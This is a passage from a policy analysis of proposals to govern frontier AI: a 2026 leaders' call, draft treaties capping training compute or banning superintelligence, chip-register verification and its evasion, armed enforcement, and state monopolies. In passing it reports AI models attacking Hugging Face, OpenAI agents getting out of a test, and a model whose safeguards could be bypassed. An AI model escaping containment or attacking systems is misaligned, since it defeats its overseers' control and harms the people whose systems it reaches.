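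- License AI companies, so that they have to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it.
- Make AI companies liable for harm, and make their executives criminally liable if a system causes significant harm.
- Halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
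- Exclude companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Four days later, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the call by urging pressure on companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement at once.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, made a similar complaint to the news agency, but said society was losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He said a world treaty would take years, but the European Union and the American government could enforce existing European law and laws against hacking now. He argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

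The history of the IAEA supports their point about time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required most countries to accept full inspections, entered into force only in 1970. The signatories of the 2026 call could also have done more themselves. Germany or Australia can require independent tests for models sold on its territory without UN approval.

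National licences work best in the countries where companies develop frontier models. Other governments can mainly apply pressure by restricting access to their markets. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the countries that require a licence. If the tests cost $1 billion, the developer will probably pay for them. If the licence also requires it to stop developing its next model everywhere, at a cost of $30 billion, it may prefer to leave those markets. The threat of exclusion could therefore get models tested, but it is much less likely to achieve the halt that Aguirre wants.

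The United States and China could each enforce a halt on their own companies, but each would worry that the other was still racing. China could not tell from a US licence whether the licensing authority had done its job. That would require some form of international checking, which could build on the national systems, as the IAEA's does. Governments that pass licensing laws now would give a later agency records to examine and officials to work with, so starting with domestic action seems better than waiting for a treaty, though it would not fully replace one.

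### Inside or outside the UN?

Stubb would prefer to put the new institution in the UN but didn't want to insist on it. He told Politico that the options should stay open so that people would not reject the institution just because it was under the UN, according to the Romanian outlet DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Both DCNews and the South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, took this as a reference to Trump's reluctance about the UN.

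Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the issue, because they are more focused than the UN. Only the G20 includes both China and the United States. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, the British leader, Andy Burnham, said he would use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, a role that may be easier for it to play because it has not signed the call.

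Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". He used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to monitor risks to the financial system. The Board has no founding treaty, and its standards are not legally binding. Governments could therefore create an AI body with the same design quickly, but that body could not compel anyone to admit inspectors.

Some ideas in the heads of government's call have already moved forward without a new institution. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the governments and companies behind November's Paris Call, which Finland joined, pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These are only promises, and they cover part of the first two demands made by the heads of government.

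An international AI agency could be run separately from the UN and still work with it, as the IAEA does. The IAEA has its own statute, budget and governing board, and works with the UN under an agreement. Its members include the Holy See, which is not a UN member. An AI agency on this model could admit states on its own terms and still report breaches to the Security Council. An agency with no UN link might be quicker to set up, but most of the African, Asian and Latin American governments outside the G20 would be left out of the founding talks.

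Leaving the UN out may not win US support. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new structures of global governance in general. Stubb's flexibility would help much more with a government that distrusts the UN but accepts international inspection than with one that rejects both.

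## Draft treaties that would cap computing power or forbid superintelligence

The heads of government who signed the September 2026 call did not define its capability thresholds or commit to any binding duties. Researchers outside government had already drafted treaties that define thresholds and impose binding duties. The strictest draft would ban superintelligence outright and allow treaty members to bomb a data centre as a last resort.

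### Three drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed that states ban all AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. The ban would cover building, owning or using such a system, whether civilian or military. Developers could train models with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if they followed safety rules. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing power they need.

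*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added a milder one. Its conditional treaty would allow large models but require developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits. If government AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause the model's development. The proposal lists provisions but, unlike the other two, has no legal articles.

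In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published the longest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They believe that developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one. Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence by any means or permitting work that "materially" advances towards it.

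| | Miotti, 2023 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central duty** | Ban AI above a compute cap; ban human-level AI and superintelligence | Audit large models; pause any that pose an unacceptable risk | Ban superintelligence and work that advances towards it |
| **Training limits** | Safety rules above 10²¹ FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | AI safety institutes choose the number | Approval above 10²²; ban above 10²⁴; ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ |
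| **Institution** | Yearly conference in Geneva; agency to be negotiated later | Network of national AI safety institutes | Executive Council, at first only the US and China, with a technical body under it |
| **Verification** | States report their own hardware; inspection rules to be negotiated later | Sales records, remote monitoring, reports from cloud companies, inspections | Chip registers, continuous monitoring on site, inspections at 24 hours' notice |
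| **States outside** | No provision | No provision | No access to AI chips or the machines that make them; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| **Exit** | Six months' notice | No provision | Twelve months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |

A conditional treaty and a ban differ in how they treat a model that does well in tests. If a company planned a model of 10²⁵ FLOP and it passed every audit, the March 2025 treaty would let the company finish it. The other two would forbid it whatever the audits found, so they would also block some harmless models. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are immature, and they quote the British AI institute's statement that the tests cannot certify a system as safe. A conditional treaty would therefore permit some dangerous models that the tests miss.

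The 2023 draft would be hard to apply to models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many developers had published the weights. A government cannot confiscate a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The November draft would let people keep using these models but limit how much further anyone may train them.

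The drafts also give the UN very different roles. Miotti makes the Secretary-General the keeper of the treaty and has states report suspected violations to the Security Council. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force. In the November draft, the United States and China can each veto any decision of the Executive Council, and the Security Council appears in the articles only as a body to appeal to before using force. The drafters argue that any agreement needs both the United States and China and that a small council can react faster. The other 191 UN members would be accepting rules that those two countries could amend without them.

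### Why the drafts count calculations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, so they use computing power as a substitute because inspectors can measure it in advance. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, although this is only an observed pattern.

Computing power also depends on hardware that few companies can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A treaty organisation could put inspectors in all of these factories, but it could never inspect everyone who writes software.

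Large groups of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. That much power requires heavy transmission lines, which are visible in ordinary satellite pictures, and the waste heat is visible in infrared ones.

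The limits apply to training because running a finished model takes far less hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model exists, no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy, so the accounting method that nuclear inspectors use doesn't work for software. If a treaty restricted dangerous models only after they appeared, inspectors would have to monitor every small computer cluster that could run them.

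But a cap on training would not prevent harm from models already trained, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The following month, Barnett, who also co-wrote the November draft, still argued that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous and could stay in use. The attack did little damage, so it doesn't refute this argument, but it does show that a government would need rules for the models that stay in use as well as the cap.

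### From chip registers to inspections

The November draft describes verification in the most detail, starting with a register of computing clusters. Within 120 days, each government would have to report every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to the treaty's technical body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Governments would update it every 90 days.

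They would then bring these chips into declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it was, under private ownership, with monitoring equipment added. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since a state could otherwise report good chips as scrap and hide them.

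Meanwhile, governments would search for undeclared clusters. They could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, look for unexplained electricity use, interview technicians and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The drafters also suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough power to disguise a data centre. They expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest would take until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline for declaring and consolidating all clusters.

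This search is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that detecting hidden clusters is the first task to become unworkable as the size limit falls. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could trace 78% to the companies that owned them. It used public sources and looked only for the largest sites, so intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

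New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and testing to its installation in a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Because the leading factory is in Taiwan, which is not a UN member, the proposal would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

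Inspectors must also check what the registered chips are doing. Operators may run finished models but may not train large new ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training large ones. They could also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this provided enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

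Monitoring devices inside the chips could eventually replace many inspectors, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms on which international proposals depend "do not yet exist at governance grade". Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that devices able to withstand a capable state are two to five years away, and their draft relies on inspectors at the site until then. Military data centres are harder to inspect because the draft lets sensitive sites limit foreign inspectors' access, and a state that wanted to cheat would presumably choose such a site.

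Finally, any party that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no state would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would at least alert the other side. Each country would also receive all the technical body's data and could keep using its own spies and satellites.

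Much of this evidence comes from the proposals' supporters. Barnett helped write the November draft, and Barten the conditional treaty. Their involvement is a reason to be cautious about their claims that verification can work, but it makes their admissions about hidden clusters more convincing.

### How far could an unregistered cluster get?

The largest cluster that may stay off the November draft's register has 16 H100s. The draft gives each chip a speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they do useful work at 40% of that speed:

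16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.33 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

Dividing each training limit by this speed gives the time that the cluster would need:

| Limit | What the limit means | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | A new model needs approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an older model | 183 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training a new model | 5 years |

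Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the lowest limit and two years for the highest. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Someone trying to cheat would use the fastest method available, so a treaty should probably rely on the shorter times.

Five years, or even two, is a long time to wait for a model that would be out of date when it was finished. The limit on further training is easier to evade, because a group that downloaded a powerful older model could pass 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in 73 days on the drafters' assumptions, without owning any chips it had to declare.

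Several small clusters working together would be faster. Twenty of them would cost about $10 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, if splitting the work between sites didn't slow it down. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are at different sites, but inspectors would have to notice the connection. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise it.

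A hidden data centre with 5,000 H100s, about half the size that satellites reliably detect, would be much more dangerous because it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under six days. The calculation therefore supports leaving very small clusters alone only if governments can find the medium-sized ones.

### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

The main technical objection to compute caps is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The November 2025 draft uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. By August 2026, the published estimates that Barnett cites ranged from a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction a year.

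At either rate, a fixed limit allows steadily more capable models. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model that would have needed 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP when the treaty began.

| Years since the treaty began | 3-fold progress a year | 60-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
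| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

If the first catastrophically dangerous model would initially take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, better algorithms would reduce that to the limit in about 4.2 years at the low rate of improvement. At the high rate, this would take a little over 13 months, which may be less time than governments need to ratify the treaty.

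In the high column, a 60-fold gain each year for three years adds up to a 216,000-fold gain. This is not a forecast, because such a pace might not last, especially if a treaty had stopped the large training runs in which companies test their ideas. Progress can also come in jumps, possibly with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power about 7-fold, according to a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite.

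A finished model can often solve harder problems if its user lets it run for longer, and a limit on training does not cover that extra computation. Barnett thinks this gap might not matter much if dangerous abilities require running a model for so long that only large, monitored clusters can do it.

All three drafts allow governments to keep lowering the limit. Under the 2023 draft, they would review it at least once a year, by which time it could be 60 times too loose. The researchers Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend a review every couple of months. In the November draft, the head of the technical body can cut a limit immediately in an emergency, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it.

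Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. After three years of 3-fold annual progress, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to hold ability constant. At the same speed as before, a permitted cluster of 16 chips could reach that in 68 days. After three years of 60-fold annual progress, the limit would be about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could pass in just over three hours. The register would then have to include every such chip in the world, and soon ordinary computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would also be morally undesirable.

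### Limiting research as well

The November draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Its Article VIII covers research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and building better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

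That boundary would be hard to draw. A team that finds a way to train a cancer-detection model with half the usual computing power may have found a method that also works for a general model. The technical body would have to decide whether the team could publish, and researchers often would not know before they started whether publication would be allowed.

The drafters think that verification is possible because few people can do the most important work. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to building frontier models. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would also check the code against a list of approved methods and treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of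 forbidden research. Such monitoring would clearly restrict researchers' liberty.

American nuclear law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the one suitable case in 1979. In practice, the scarcity of uranium reinforced nuclear secrecy. A few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new algorithm, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a small project might escape notice.

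AI itself may undermine the limits. Barnett points out that watching human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that work on how to detect forbidden research could show people how to hide it.

The importance of these restrictions depends on the true rate of progress. If it is close to 3-fold a year, regular cuts to the compute limit could keep a treaty useful for several years even if some forbidden research continued. If it is close to 60-fold, the treaty would depend almost entirely on the research limits, which have less evidence behind them than any other part of the scheme. The other two drafts do not limit research, so they depend entirely on how fast governments can lower the threshold.

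### States that stay out

A country that stays outside a treaty could still build a superintelligence that threatens everyone. The 2023 draft has no article on countries that refuse to join. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. They consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract other countries.

The November draft makes access to hardware the main incentive to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, under monitoring, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Sales of the machines that make AI chips would also normally be refused to outsiders, and even sales between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council. A country outside could still rent chips in a member's data centre, watched by inspectors, but the drafters mention cutting off this access too if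 necessary.

This could work well against most countries, because they could not soon build their own supply chains for advanced chips. The obvious gap is smuggling, which Scher and colleagues think has already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A non-member that put even 100,000 of them in one data centre could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. A centre of that size would be very difficult to hide, but other states would have almost no time to respond once training started.

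The rules for leaving are nearly as strict as the rules for staying out. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Most governments could probably be pressured into complying, but the United States and China could not, since no one else is strong enough to take their data centres away. North Korea, which has far less power than either, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

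The drafters mention some stronger safeguards that they left out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either side disable the chips permanently. They could also make new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, or put the most important data centres in third countries. These measures would make leaving the treaty much less attractive, but they would also let a foreign government shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on.

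### Could enforcement start a war?

Article XII of the November draft permits "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It could act against a member or a non-member. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, but a member could skip them in an emergency.

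The draft requires the action to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain the action's purpose and state the conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence anyway and that clear rules would deter cheating and limit abuse. They also expect that an attacker could usually disable data centres without much harm to people nearby.

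Other articles weaken these restraints. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims to create superintelligence. That presumption would cover a university in a non-member state that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Bombing the university would surely be disproportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, and since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block any finding against itself.

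The legal argument is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and it has long been disputed whether states may strike before one happens. Members could agree among themselves not to retaliate against a measured strike, but non-members would have made no such promise.

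The drafters cite as precedents the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of these led to a nuclear war, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in Russia, China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and these states are among the best able to build a secret project.

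The decision to strike would depend heavily on guesswork, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a project in a nuclear-armed state has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, an average of 8 million deaths. Suppose also that a strike would certainly stop the project but would have a 1-in-100 chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion, an average of 10 million deaths. The strike would then be worse than the project. If the project's chance of killing everyone were 1 in 100, the average would be 80 million deaths, and the strike would look justified. Nobody can measure which of these chances is closer to the truth, and a government might have only days to decide.

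The threat of force is therefore least credible and most dangerous when made against strong states. An agreement between the United States and China would have to rest mainly on each believing that superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, together with enough inspection to show that the other was not building it. The conditional treaty leaves each member to enforce it on its own territory and suggests an international inspectorate to reduce suspicion between states. This avoids authorising an attack, but members would have no agreed response if a government let a dangerous project continue.

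## The demand that states hold a monopoly over advanced AI

The draft treaties would stop governments as well as companies from building the most powerful systems. A more demanding proposal is a state monopoly, under which only states, singly or jointly, may develop or hold the most advanced AI. Governments would have to enforce a ban on everyone else and also run a laboratory that the rest of the world could trust.

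### Who asks for a monopoly

Few people have explicitly called for states to hold a monopoly over advanced AI. The clearest demand is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies against the risk of extinction, would give the same consortium an exclusive mandate and cap computing power globally.

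Neither text addresses its demand to the UN. The consortium would be established by its own treaty. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI rejected the underlying idea in 2024, calling it an "illusion" that any one state or group of states could or should control AI.

People who appeal to the UN usually ask for licensing rather than a state monopoly. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Jerome Glenn, who chairs a panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly, asks for national licensing systems, a UN convention and a study of whether to found a UN agency. His convention could include joint research facilities for the riskier systems, but companies could still build AGI under the terms of their licences. Under a monopoly, a company could build it only if it worked for the state.

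Unlike a state monopoly, the ban in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty covers both civilian and military development, so it gives states no privilege. The treaty does let a future agency research powerful AI and lift the ban once the agency can build such systems safely. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) again calls for a prohibition, which would amount to a monopoly only if it exempted a state laboratory.

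### Three forms and two hard cases

A state monopoly can take three forms:

- **National ownership:** each state takes over its own leading developers and forbids private ones to build frontier models.
- **A joint laboratory:** several states own the only laboratory that may build them.
- **Exclusive contracts:** private companies build them, but only for the state.

In every form of the demand, the monopoly comes from the prohibition on everyone else. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. None of the three has a monopoly, because private developers can still compete with them.

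A company that trains a model for a defence ministry, in a building the ministry guards, may or may not be part of a state monopoly. If the ministry holds the weights and decides how to use them, and nobody may build a similar model for anyone else, the state has a monopoly even though a private firm pays the engineers. If the company may sell a version to banks, the ministry is only a large customer. If the ministry is the only buyer but the company keeps a copy of the weights after the contract ends, the monopoly is incomplete because the company still holds the model.

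The American military was a customer of Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the company put its model Claude into classified systems but set limits on its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Under a state monopoly, a contractor could set such limits only if the state agreed.

States cannot monopolize a model whose weights are already public, because no government can recall the copies. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, a column from July 2026, notes that some of the largest American companies use Chinese models with public weights. A monopoly could therefore cover only newer models, and it would need a worldwide ban on publishing their weights. If the best public model trailed the state's best by six months, the monopoly would amount to a six-month lead. If publication stopped, the lead would grow as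 the state's researchers continued their work, although outsiders could narrow it by training the old public models further.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

The consortium is the most complete design for a joint laboratory. Its members would forbid all other training runs above a set limit, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs, which should be fairly easy because these companies already measure what their customers use. Members would later keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and chip-making machines to states that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

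Companies could keep developing AI below the limit. Systems above a second, lower threshold would be subject to closer monitoring, reports and audits by national authorities. Systems for narrow tasks, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would be unaffected.

The suggested limit is the same as the one in the 2023 draft treaty and is just as outdated. Many existing models exceed it, so a consortium founded now would have to tolerate them or try to ban their use. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower the limit as algorithms improve, which would put even more existing models above it.

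#### What the laboratory would do

The consortium's task would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that took much longer. Its researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, and redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. They would first try to match existing abilities with a "provably safe" design, and only then slowly make the models more capable. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

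Nobody knows whether such a proof is possible. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, and that these may be less capable than ordinary ones. Without a proof, the monopoly would in effect be a ban combined with a research institute. That outcome would be consistent with a strict safety-first policy, but governments that had joined for the benefits might not accept it.

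Safety research could also make AI more dangerous. For example, researchers might make a model easier to understand by getting the same ability out of a smaller neural network. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest networks and build a far more capable model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

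#### Security

The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Guards and biometric locks would protect the site, and scientists would know only about their own part of the project. They would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for revealing secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. An isolated network would have closed the route OpenAI's agents used to get out of their test in July 2026, provided it was set up correctly.

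To show that secrecy can work, the proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The project is a poor example because it hid its work from the public but not from the Soviet Union, which received details of the bomb's design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies. An AI laboratory would have fewer staff to watch, but a spy could steal a finished model on a small drive. Fuchs, by contrast, could pass on only knowledge, and Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium.

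Hausenloy and colleagues also recognize that research at a single laboratory might be too narrow. They mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and accept that the network would be harder to guard.

#### Members and benefits

The United States and China could lead the project with a small group of other countries, as long as they promised early on that every country could join. Wide membership conflicts with security, because each additional government is another possible source of leaks. The proposal therefore calls for broad participation in the ban but restricts who can take part in the research. Ghana, for example, would enforce the limit on its territory and share in the benefits, but Ghanaian scientists would enter the laboratory only if selected on the basis of expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, national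 balance.

The first benefits would be scientific, such as new medicines. This knowledge is easy to share because giving it to one more country costs almost nothing. Profits would be harder to share. They could be large if the consortium later built general-purpose systems that it considered safe, and the proposal would share them "equitably" but gives no formula. If profits were $100 billion a year, a country that had 18% of the members' population and had paid 3% of the costs would receive $18 billion if the money were divided by population, but $3 billion if it were divided by contribution.

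The proposal also lacks a voting rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The United States and China would probably each want a veto, because without one they could lose control of the most powerful technology in the world to a majority of other states. But either country could then use its veto to withhold a medicine that everyone else wanted.

#### Would governments agree?

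Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly do not address the politics. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first stop large training runs at home and a treaty would follow. They draw hope from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers had other gases to sell instead. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

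They nevertheless think an international monopoly deserves another look, and suggest two safeguards that might reassure the great powers. The first is to require a digital key from each power before a training run can start. The second is to build the laboratory where any of them could destroy it with a conventional strike, so that nobody could capture it and use it against the rest. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a neutral and secure place, perhaps Singapore. A site can be secure against theft and still be open to a strike, but Singapore is a bad choice for the second safeguard because a strike there would endanger some six million people.

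### National projects

The best-known argument for a national project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He argued that only a government could keep the model weights from Chinese spies and put such a powerful weapon under a proper chain of command.

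Aschenbrenner imagined that the leading AI companies would join a national effort more or less voluntarily, rather than being seized by the military. Their relationship to the Pentagon would be like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which is close to a monopoly by exclusive contract. The purpose is almost the opposite of the consortium's, because he wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China. He hoped that a comfortable lead would give them time to be careful.

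In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and give the project first claim on supplies. This would make the government a very large customer of these companies. The Commission did not ask Congress to take over any company or forbid private work outside the programme, though people often describe the proposal as nationalisation. A safety-first policy would reject its aim of racing.

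#### The argument in 2026

In 2026 several groups in the United States discussed taking over AI companies, for different reasons. The Pentagon wanted access. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that in February it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service, and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. The state wanted to remove a developer's limits on the use of AI, so more state control would not necessarily have meant more safety.

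In June, the dispute was over government ownership of shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to take shares for the public through a tax paid in stock, and Trump was also considering public stakes. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026). Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, thought supporters of nationalising the laboratories had the momentum (Fortune, 2026). A government that owns shares earns dividends and may get a seat on the board, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building AI.

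Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders came closer to proposing full public ownership in August. They want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, and to separate the companies' research from their data centres. Congress would supervise the research, as it does the national laboratories, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders expect that other private laboratories may remain, so the state would still not have a monopoly. They consider AGI a fanciful goal, and want public ownership mainly so that AI serves users instead of shareholders.

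In October, Ackerman (2026) renewed the safety argument in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

The American government has been gaining influence over AI companies without buying them. The Cairo Review calls this "soft nationalization" and expects it to progress from reports and tests to permission for certain releases, and then to classified work in secure facilities. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, but the Cairo Review interprets this as planning for an emergency. In mid-2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because its safeguards could be bypassed, although Anthropic disputed that the problem was serious enough to justify the restriction.

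A state that controlled releases would have much of a monopolist's power, because it could keep the best models for itself. Like market approval, release controls would do less to prevent loss of control over AI, because they would not cover models that a company is still training or testing. Under a state monopoly, the state would also decide whether to begin training.

### The case for a monopoly

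#### The monopoly of force

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Citizens may not raise private armies, however well they would run them. If advanced AI becomes a means of overpowering a state, private ownership of it seems to violate the same principle.

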